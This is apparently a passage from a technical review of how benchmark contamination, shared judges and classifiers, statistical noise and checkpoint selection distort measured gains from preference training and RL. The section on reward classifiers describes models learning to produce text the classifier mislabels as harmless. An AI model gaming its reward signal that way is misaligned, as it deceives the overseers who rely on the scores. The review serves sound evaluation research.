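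Completion tests also detect fewer memorized questions in finished models than in pretrained ones. Wu and colleagues found that the pretrained Qwen3 14B could complete 43.6% of MATH500 questions exactly when given the first 60%, while the finished version could complete only 7.4%. The finished model still reached the right answer on 24.8% of these partial questions, so it had probably become less likely to continue a text rather than forgotten the benchmark. Post-training also included supervised fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning may not have caused the change. Either way, a test that finds no memorized questions is more informative when it is run on the pretrained model.

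*LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's internal representations to look for signs that it was trained on a question. The method blanks out key details of the question and measures how much the representation changes compared with similar questions. It also compares paraphrases of the question, whose representations tend to be unusually uniform if the model has memorised it. In the best case, the method ranked a question from the model's reinforcement learning data as more likely to have been trained on than a new one 80% of the time. It caught 46% of the trained questions while wrongly flagging 5% of the new ones. At those rates, on a 500-question benchmark with 50 leaks, it would flag about 23 leaked questions and 23 clean ones.

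Even that may be optimistic, because Gwak and colleagues compared 30 olympiad problems from each model's training data with 30 problems from AIME 2026. The detector could have picked up differences between the two sources as well as signs of memorization. A fairer test would split one set of problems at random and train the model on half, as Wang and colleagues did.

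## Shared prompts, classifiers and judges in safety and helpfulness tests

Most safety and helpfulness tests have no answer key to leak, but sharing a source of prompts, a toxicity classifier or a judge between training and testing can still inflate their scores. Overlap through the preference data or the reward exaggerates the gain from preference training, while overlap through the SFT data hides some of that gain. For example, adding Chatbot Arena data to one model's SFT mix more than doubled its win rate on Arena-Hard. In the best-known case of leaked prompts, however, the gain on TruthfulQA persisted without those prompts.

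### TruthfulQA questions in UltraFeedback

UltraFeedback, the dataset with the best average result in the fourteen-dataset comparison, took its prompts from several public collections, including the TruthfulQA benchmark. According to *UltraFeedback* (2023), its developers searched for 13-word sequences shared with AlpacaEval and two other test sets, and removed the 48 matching samples. They did not thoroughly check other benchmarks and advised users to do so.

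*UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*, posted by natolambert on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, points out that the open model Zephyr-7B-beta was trained on the contaminated UltraFeedback data and probably gained an unrealistic boost. Lambert also lists other overlaps, including one between safety evaluations and WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations.

A TruthfulQA question in preference data comes with model-written answers and a verdict on which is better. That could still teach a model what kind of answer to give. Ivison and colleagues trained the same SFT model with DPO on the prompts from each of UltraFeedback's sources separately, and on a cleaned version of the whole dataset without the TruthfulQA questions:

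| Source of prompts | Pairs | Truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT baseline) | – | 56.6% |
| TruthfulQA | 811 | 55.7% |
| FalseQA (questions with false premises) | 2,339 | 60.8% |
| UltraChat | 9,929 | 59.9% |
| Evol-Instruct | 10,000 | 58.4% |
| ShareGPT | 19,948 | 60.2% |
| Flan V2 | 20,939 | 62.4% |
| Whole dataset without TruthfulQA | 60,908 | 69.3% |

The benchmark's own questions were the only training source that didn't raise the score. They were also the smallest set, so the model may have had too little training to change. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on the whole dataset with these questions left in, so we can't tell how much, if anything, they would add to the 12.7-point gain achieved without them.

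Training on UltraFeedback directly rewarded truthful answers, which explains the rest of the gain. As *Helpful or Safe?* describes, the dataset's raw labels score truthfulness and honesty along with helpfulness and instruction following. DPO on Anthropic's human preferences also raised the score, by 9.0 points.

Later preference data has much less verbatim overlap. For the preference data used to train Tülu 3's 8B model, *SmolTulu* (2024) reports an overlap of 0.61% with TruthfulQA (equivalent to 5 of 817 questions), 1.24% with AlpacaEval (10 of 805), 0.02% with MATH and zero with GSM8K. Copied prompts in the preference data therefore cannot explain Tülu 3's large math gains from DPO, although reworded problems or earlier training data still could.

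Shared prompts can also affect tests of reward models. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) found RewardBench prompts in its training data, removed the affected pairs and retrained, with "virtually identical" results. The paper suggests that many of the removed pairs expressed different preferences from the ones RewardBench tests, in which case seeing the prompts would not have helped.

### Training on Chatbot Arena data

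A model can also benefit from training on prompts that resemble a test's prompts but aren't among them. Arena-Hard's 500 prompts come from Chatbot Arena, and so does a lot of training data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports an experiment on how much this helps. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter base model from the AI company Cohere three times, each time for 1,300 steps of 128 examples. They varied only the share of examples from Arena conversations and drew the rest from a mixture of instruction-following, multilingual, mathematics and programming data.

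GPT-4o then compared each model's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

| Share of Arena data in SFT | Arena-Hard win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% in the Cohere experiment, which used no preference training, equals about 204 Elo points. That is roughly twice what the RLHF stage added to Rufus-Air on either part of the newer version of Arena-Hard used to test it. The comparison is rough because the models, opponents and judges differed, but a change in SFT data can evidently move this benchmark more than a whole RLHF stage.

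The direction of the bias therefore depends on which training stage uses the Arena data. If a developer first uses it in preference training, as Arena votes, the measured gain includes the benefit of familiarity with Arena's prompts. If the SFT model was trained on Arena data, it already has that benefit, so preference training has less to add.

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of the answers that came with them. Arena conversations contain answers from many chat models, and imitating those answers could have improved the model's style or quality on any chat test. MMLU is a weak check on this because multiple-choice scores don't measure how well an answer is written. A test on open-ended requests from another source would be more informative.

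*Arena Learning* (2024) provides some evidence that a large gain on Arena-Hard can carry over to other benchmarks. After a 7-billion-parameter model was trained over several rounds on data from simulated Arena battles, its Arena-Hard score rose from 5.2 to 31.5, its length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 8.2% to 34.2%, and its average on a public leaderboard of standard tests from 57.75 to 68.08. This does not contradict the flat MMLU scores in the Cohere experiment, because the data were of a different kind and the training was longer.

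Rufus-Air's gain from RLHF is less exposed to this problem than it might seem, because the RLHF stage used no Arena prompts. Chang and colleagues do not list Arena-Hard among the benchmarks they screened the SFT data against, so related prompts could have entered at that stage, but they would have raised the score before RLHF as well as after it.

### Held-out prompts from the same dataset

Researchers often train a model on most of a preference dataset and test it on prompts they held back. The model doesn't train on the exact test prompts, but the two sets still share topics and phrasing, and often reflect the same annotators' tastes. Any gain may therefore be smaller on prompts from other sources.

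Spiesberger and colleagues measured this kind of narrow improvement on tests with known answers. When they fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of the ZebraLogic puzzles, accuracy rose by 11.5 points on that half and by 6.5 points on the half the model had not seen. They trained the model to imitate worked solutions, so the size of the effect may not carry over to preference training, but the problem with the test is the same.

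This favors preference training when the SFT baseline's data came from elsewhere, because only the preference-trained model has been trained on the dataset's prompts. If the SFT model was trained on the preferred answers in the same dataset, both models have seen the prompts and much of the advantage cancels.

Olmo 3's SFT data included prompts from WildJailbreak, which also supplies one of its safety tests, so that test could favor the SFT baseline. The 7B Instruct model refused fewer of that test's harmful prompts after DPO, and part of the drop may have occurred because DPO weakened refusal behavior specific to WildJailbreak's style of prompt. However, the model's unsafe-response rate also rose on tests from other sources, so the overlap is unlikely to explain the whole decline.

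### When one classifier gives both the reward and the grade

The same toxicity classifier can supply the reward in reinforcement learning and then score the trained model. This biases comparisons with a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) baseline in favor of reinforcement learning, because training teaches the model to produce text that the classifier mislabels as harmless. The SFT baseline doesn't have this advantage unless its developers used the same classifier to filter the example answers.

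A separate classifier reduces the bias, but by how much depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose that training lowers true toxicity by $g$ points and lowers the reward classifier's score by a further $h$ points through its errors. If a second classifier has errors of the same size, with correlation $\rho$ to those of the first, the expected improvements are

$$\text{reward classifier: } g + h, \qquad \text{separate classifier: } g + \rho h$$

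For example, suppose the true improvement is 6 points, the exploited error is 4 points and the correlation is 0.5. The reward classifier then shows an improvement of 10 points and the separate one shows 8, which is closer to the truth but still too high. Classifiers trained on the same data, such as Perspective and Detoxify, probably share many errors, so using one to check the other would remove less of the bias.

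In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) kept the two roles separate. They trained GPT-Neo, an open pretrained model with 2.7 billion parameters, to continue prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. A hate-speech classifier supplied the reward, and a version of PPO with a KL penalty updated the model over 300 rounds of 64 continuations each.

The test prompts were 200 toxic comments from Wiki-Toxic, a dataset not used in training, and were much longer than the training prompts. A classifier that had played no part in training scored the continuations. Toxicity still fell, so the improvement was not confined to the reward classifier or to RealToxicityPrompts. The main result was that filtering out harmful training samples let the model reach ordinary PPO's best test score more than three times as fast, averaged over three runs.

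Liu and colleagues also checked whether the filtered method gained its advantage by producing worse text. At equal toxicity, its continuations were more varied than ordinary PPO's and more predictable to a separate language model, which suggests that they were at least as fluent.

The experiment is a good example of how to test, but it provides little evidence of what RLHF adds to SFT, because GPT-Neo had no SFT stage. The separate classifier also comes from a toolkit for Danish, so its accuracy on English text needs checking.

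This problem does not affect the main toxicity results for InstructGPT or for the Llama and Pythia models, since Perspective scored their outputs but did not supply their rewards.

### Judges related to the labeller

The same bias can arise when a language model labels the preferences and then judges the model trained on them. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much judges favor models trained on the judges' own output. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then fine-tuned separate copies of the pretrained Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B models on each set of answers.

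Next, they compared the resulting models in pairs on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, with the models that had written the training answers as judges. Let $w$ be a trained model's win rate according to the judge it learned from, and $v$ its win rate according to the judge its opponent learned from. The preference leakage score is the average over the two trained models of

$$\frac{w-v}{w+v}$$

If both judges are fair and agree, the score is 0. If each judge gives its own student 60% and the other student 40%, the score is 20%. The results, averaged over the two benchmarks, were:

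| Pair of judges | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

If the two models are equally good and the judges equally biased, a score of 23.6% means each judge gives its own student a win rate of about 62%. The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 show that the bias is not inevitable. But these two judges may prefer similar answers, and each would then favor the other's student about as much as its own.

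Judges from the same company as the teacher model also favored its students, though less strongly. The leakage score for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash was 8.9% with GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges, and 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Using a different model from the same company as a judge can therefore reduce the problem but may not remove it.

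Li and colleagues also tested preference training. They fine-tuned Mistral on human-written answers, sampled two responses to each prompt, had GPT-4o and Gemini each choose between them, and applied DPO to each set of choices. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% when the model imitated the judges' own answers. For evenly matched models, a leakage score of 5.2% corresponds to a win rate of about 53% from the related judge.

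This difference affects comparisons with an SFT baseline. If only the preference labels came from the judge, its bias exaggerates the gain from preference training, probably by a modest amount. If the judge or a related model wrote the SFT answers, the judge may favor the baseline and make the gain look too small. The experiment compared two trained models with each other, not with their SFT baselines, so it gives only a rough idea of the size of either effect.

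Much of the bias seems to come from style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their characteristic style, the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing their formatting lowered it to 9.8%. The judges could not reliably recognize their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained to identify which of three students had written an answer was right 82.4% of the time.

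A judge with a high leakage score may still be right, since its student may have learned a reasonable idea of quality that the other judge doesn't share. Comparing the judge's choices with human choices is a better check. In comparisons involving models trained on GPT-4's output, GPT-4 wrongly preferred the related model more often than it wrongly preferred the other one. The two error rates differed by 17.8 percentage points, and correcting GPT-4's scores with a separate calibration set reduced the gap to 7.3 points.

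GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and also judges AlpacaEval. In the fourteen-dataset study, training on UltraFeedback raised the instruction-following score, which includes AlpacaEval, by 8.6 points, and training on human votes from Chatbot Arena raised it by about 6.5 points. A model can therefore improve substantially under a GPT-4 judge even when GPT-4 did not supply the labels. Claude Sonnet 4 judged Rufus-Air. Chang and colleagues name DeepSeek and Qwen models among the sources of Rufus-Air's SFT answers, but no version of Claude.

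### When practice on the tested task is fair

If a test represents what users will ask, training on similar requests should help those users, so it is not necessarily cheating. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that any substantial rise in a model's Arena score must come from a better model. It also objects that the Cohere experiment used Arena-Hard, which has 500 fixed prompts and a model judge, and so does not show that Arena data would raise scores from human voters by the same amount.

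That objection holds for the experiment, but live voting doesn't fully remove the advantage of having seen earlier prompts. In a sample of requests sent to Cohere's models, *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. Real users also repeat themselves, so some of this advantage would carry over to ordinary use.

Arena's visitors may not resemble a product's users. They lean toward software developers, and the site limits prompts to 12,000 characters, which excludes long documents. A released sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The mix also changes over time, with the share of prompts in languages other than English rising from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A gain on Arena prompts could reflect real improvement as a general chatbot but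 still be a poor guide to how well the model would summarize contracts.

The argument for practice is weaker for safety tests. Attackers, unlike ordinary users, choose their prompts to make a model fail, and they can switch to a new kind of prompt once an old one stops working. A model that has learned to refuse one dataset's jailbreaks is safer against those jailbreaks, but its score on further examples from the same dataset may overstate how well it would resist other kinds of attack.

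### Safety scores that track capability

A safety score can rise without any overlap if the test partly measures general ability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues compared safety benchmarks with general capability across dozens of language models. Many safety scores correlated strongly with capability and with the computing power used in training. They warn that developers could present ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety.

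A correlation of this kind makes the score weak evidence that a safety method worked, especially when the models being compared differ in size or pretraining. The score is still meaningful, because a model that knows more may repeat fewer falsehoods, which benefits its users.

Comparing one model before and after a training stage avoids much of this problem, because size and pretraining stay the same. The stage could still raise both capability and safety scores, so reporting the two together helps. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, scores for factual knowledge barely changed, so a general increase in knowledge cannot explain the largest gains in truthfulness. In Tülu 3's 8B model, DPO raised the mathematics scores while lowering the safety average.

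## Chance variation and checkpoint selection

A benchmark score would change somewhat if the test had different questions, or if the same model answered the same questions again. A difference of one or two points between two training stages can easily be due to chance on a 1,000-question test, as can a difference of ten points on a 30-question exam. Training seeds, test settings and the choice of checkpoint add uncertainty, and researchers seldom repeat preference training often enough to measure it.

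### The standard error of a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from all the questions it could have contained. If a model tries each of $n$ questions once and answers a share $p$ correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95% of the time, the score is within two standard errors of what the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. If two models' errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

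$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}$$

During RLVR, the score of Tülu 3's 8B model rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, which has 1,319 problems. The two scores have standard errors of 1.00 and 0.91 points, and the standard error of their difference is 1.35 points. The 3.3-point rise is therefore about 2.4 standard errors. If RLVR had no effect, a change at least that large in either direction would occur about 1.5% of the time.

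These formulas assume that the questions are independent. DROP has many questions about each passage, so a model that misreads one passage can lose several marks. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error of one DROP score tripled from 0.44 to 1.34 points. DPO lowered the 70B Tülu 3 model's DROP score by 3.1 points. With Miller's figures, that is 5 standard errors of the difference if the questions are independent, but only 1.6 after the correction.

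### Why pairing helps

Two stages of the same model usually find the same questions hard. A paired analysis takes advantage of this by calculating the difference on each question before averaging. With $\rho$ for the correlation between the two models' results across questions, the standard error becomes

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

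When two models' scores have equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, the paired standard error of their difference equals the standard error of a single score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that this equality is a good rule of thumb for many benchmarks. By that rule, the GSM8K rise is about 3.3 standard errors.

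The size of the rise in standard errors depends on how many answers changed. A rise of 3.3 points is about 44 problems. If the trained model solved 44 problems that the earlier model had missed and lost none, the rise would be 6.7 standard errors. If it gained 144 and lost 100, the rise would be 2.8 standard errors. Both cases give the same published averages, but Lambert and colleagues released the checkpoints and the evaluation code, so anyone can make the paired comparison for Tülu 3.

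The table shows the smallest difference that reaches the usual 95% threshold when both models score around 80% and try each question once. The paired column uses Wang's rule, and the AIME row is approximate because the exam has few questions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Standard error of one score | Threshold, unpaired | Threshold, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 30 | 7.3 | 20 | 14 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 2.8 | 7.9 | 5.6 |
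| MATH500 | 500 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

A test needs more questions than this to detect a real improvement reliably. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time takes about 969 questions, under fairly favorable assumptions, including no randomness in the answers. With one random attempt per question, the same formula gives about 3,900.

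Averaging several attempts per question reduces the part of the error that comes from random variation in the model's answers. For HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, Wang estimates that pairing and averaging together lower the threshold from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Miller advises against lowering the temperature for this purpose, because doing so changes the model's behavior and can make the score depend more on which questions are in the test.

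Testing on more benchmarks also makes it more likely that at least one score will appear to change by chance. Tülu 3's development suite has 12 scores. If a training stage had no real effect on any of them and their errors were independent, there would still be a 46% chance that at least one showed a statistically significant change at the 95% confidence level.

### Rufus-Air's small losses on AIME

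Rufus-Air's reasoning stage lowered its score by 2.8 points on AIME 2025 and 2.6 on AIME 2026. Chang and colleagues dismiss both drops because each is smaller than the 3.3 points one problem is worth. That argument is incomplete, because their standard AIME score is an average over 32 attempts per problem. A drop this small could still be a real decline if, for example, the model became slightly less reliable on several problems.

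Repeated tests of the same model are better evidence that the drops are not meaningful. Two evaluations of the SFT checkpoint on AIME 2025, under the same conditions and with eight attempts per problem, differed by 4.6 points. With 32 attempts, the gap should shrink by roughly half, to 2.3 points, which is still close to the size of the drops. AIME 2025 also has only 30 problems, a small sample of competition mathematics regardless of how many times the model attempts each one.

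Equal caution applies to the gain from the same stage. Rufus-Air rose from 68.2% to 73.5% on GPQA Diamond, the test that Chang and colleagues used to tune the stage, then fell to 67.9% after the next stage. One later checkpoint scored 71.1% in one evaluation and 73.4% in another. In Miller's example, a 198-question test, the size of GPQA Diamond, can reliably detect only differences of at least 7.5 points, even with ten attempts per question.

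### Seeds, settings and graders

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine reasoning models with 20 random seeds each. The seed determines a program's random choices, so changing it changes the sampled answers. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and up to 13 on the 40-problem AMC benchmark.

The standard error for a single attempt already includes this variation, along with variation from the choice of questions. Over ten seeds, one 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The formula for a single score gives a standard error of 8.3 points. Subtracting the variance across seeds leaves a standard error of about 6.7 points from the choice of questions, which repeated runs cannot remove.

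Other sources of variation are outside the formula altogether:

| What changed | Test | Change in score (points) | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | AIME 2024, AMC and MATH500 | Up to 15 | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Top-p, which excludes unlikely tokens | The same three | Up to 8 | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Computer hardware | AIME 2024 | Up to 8 | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
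| Evaluation software | AIME 2024 | 0 for one model, 4.5 for another | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Method of extracting answers | MATH | Up to 10 | Lambert and colleagues |
| Training seed in SFT, 8B model | Average of 12 scores | 0.3 across five runs | Lambert and colleagues |
| Training seed in SFT, 70B model | Average of 12 scores | 2.6 across three runs | Lambert and colleagues |

Evaluating both stages with the same settings removes much of this variation, but not when training changes how the model responds to a setting. For example, the measured difference between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its instruction-tuned version depends heavily on the chat format, which only the instruction-tuned version was trained to use.

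Training seeds matter more directly, because a before-and-after comparison usually has only one training run for each stage. DPO raised the average for Tülu 3's 8B model by 4.3 points, far more than the spread between SFT seeds. It raised the 70B model's average by 3.3 points, only slightly more than the 2.6-point spread between SFT seeds. Lambert and colleagues varied the seed only in SFT, so the variation between DPO runs could be larger or smaller.

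Changing the model judge can also change the size of an effect. In the Cognizant tests of Olmo 3 7B Instruct, DPO raised the rate of unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench by 2.3 points with Claude as the judge and by 10.7 points with the benchmark's own judge. Tu and colleagues recommend scoring the same answers with several versions of the judge's instructions and reporting the spread.

Errors of this kind can make published uncertainty estimates too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines underestimate standard errors by 40% to 60%. With a correction of that size, the rise in the GSM8K example would be only 1.0 to 1.5 standard errors without pairing. The correction for GSM8K is probably smaller, because the benchmark has exact answers and needs no model judge.

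### Published scores tested again

Tu and colleagues retested seven models trained with RLVR, using one set of prompts, one answer checker and an average of 32 attempts. They compared the results with 14 published scores. The published scores ranged from 6.4 points below the new ones to 15.8 points above.

Six of the seven published AIME 2024 scores were higher than the new ones, by 6.4 points on average. Random error alone should make the published scores higher about as often as lower, so researchers may have favored settings or checkpoints that did well on this popular test. But the original tests used different sampling settings and ways of averaging, which could explain some of the pattern.

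Hochlehnert and colleagues independently retested three of the same models and the model from which all three were trained. The AIME 2024 scores were:

| Model | Published | Tu and colleagues | Hochlehnert and colleagues, mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model (R1-Distill 1.5B) | – | – | 28.7 ± 4.8 |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 30.9 | 29.7 ± 4.6 |
| STILL-3 | 39.3 | 31.5 | 34.7 ± 5.5 |
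| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 38.5 | 37.0 ± 6.6 |

The two sets of new scores broadly agree. Open-RS3 was hardly better than its starting model, while DeepScaleR kept a gain of about 8 points. Larger gains on longer tests also remained. Three versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with reinforcement learning scored between 76.5% and 79.4% on MATH500, compared with 64.3% for the pretrained model. All of these models used RLVR, so the results are a reason for caution about measurement, but they don't show how much RLHF studies exaggerate gains.

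### Choosing a checkpoint on the reported test

Developers usually save many checkpoints during training and release the one that scores best. If they choose it on the same benchmark they report, the score tends to be too high, because this favors checkpoints whose scores were raised by random error. Suppose all the checkpoints are equally good, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $s$. The best score then exceeds the true one by an average of $1.16s$ for 5 checkpoints, $1.54s$ for 10 and $1.87s$ for 20.

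Only errors that differ between checkpoints contribute to selection bias. If the test happens to have easy questions, every checkpoint scores higher and the choice between them is unaffected. Neighboring checkpoints also tend to make similar mistakes, which reduces the bias further.

For Tülu 3's 8B model, Lambert and colleagues evaluated RLVR checkpoints every 100 training steps and picked the one with the best overall performance on MATH and IFEval. They also report scores on these two tests as results, with gains over the DPO model of 1.7 points on MATH and 1.3 on IFEval. If ten equally good checkpoints had independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 point on IFEval, choosing the best on that test alone would add an average of 1.5 points, more than the reported gain. Choosing on two tests weakens this effect, so the IFEval gain may still be real, but it is too small to be convincing.

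The 3.3-point gain on GSM8K is less exposed to selection bias, because GSM8K was not one of the two tests used to choose the checkpoint. It was still part of the development suite, and the suite's average score guided the choice of preference data. Some other 8B runs reached 89.4% on GSM8K or 84.8% on IFEval, about 2 points above the released model, but they tended to do worse on other tests. Reporting the best run for each benchmark would have exaggerated the gains much more.

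Selection can also favor the baseline. Lambert and colleagues kept the best SFT run at each model size, which may make the later gain from DPO look smaller than it would if they had started from a typical run.

Chang and colleagues chose the coding checkpoint that scored highest on LiveCodeBench, then used the same test to report the stage's gain of 7.3 points. This selection probably explains little of the gain, because the score had already risen from 68.6% before the stage to 74.5% in the first phase of training. It peaked at 75.9%.

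The remedy is to choose a checkpoint using one set of tests and report its scores on another. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues built a second suite, with different tests of mathematics, knowledge, coding and instruction following, and did not look at its scores during development. The second suite has no safety test, so Tülu 3's safety results lack this check.

### How often researchers repeat the training

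Repeating an evaluation takes much less compute than repeating the training, and is more common. Olmo 3's stage comparisons and Rufus-Air's RLHF results, for instance, come from single training runs. The DPO experiments mentioned earlier used ten seeds, but they measured the effect of label noise, not what DPO adds to SFT.

All eight of Hou and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs scored higher on MATH than the SFT model, which is good evidence that the gain does not depend on one lucky run. However, all eight are compared with the same baseline score, so if that score was low by chance, every gain would look larger than it is.

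Some large effects recur across models. In all three Nemotron-Cascade models, RLHF improved programming and worsened instruction following. DPO reduced refusals on DoAnythingNow, a set of 300 jailbreak prompts, from 88.3% to 69.7% in Tülu 3 8B and from 93.7% to 69.0% in the 70B model. The drop for the 8B model is more than 5 unpaired standard errors. Refusals also fell in Olmo 3 7B Instruct, though by less, but not in the Think version. The Allen Institute for AI built both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, so their results are not fully independent.

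Other effects are less consistent across model families, including the effect of preference training on sycophancy in Yang and colleagues' tests and the effect of random rewards in Shao and colleagues' experiments. A result from one family may therefore be real but not apply to another.

Repeating preference training on small models need not take long. In one of Lambert and colleagues' comparisons, a DPO run took about four hours on a single machine, so ten runs with different seeds would take less than two days.
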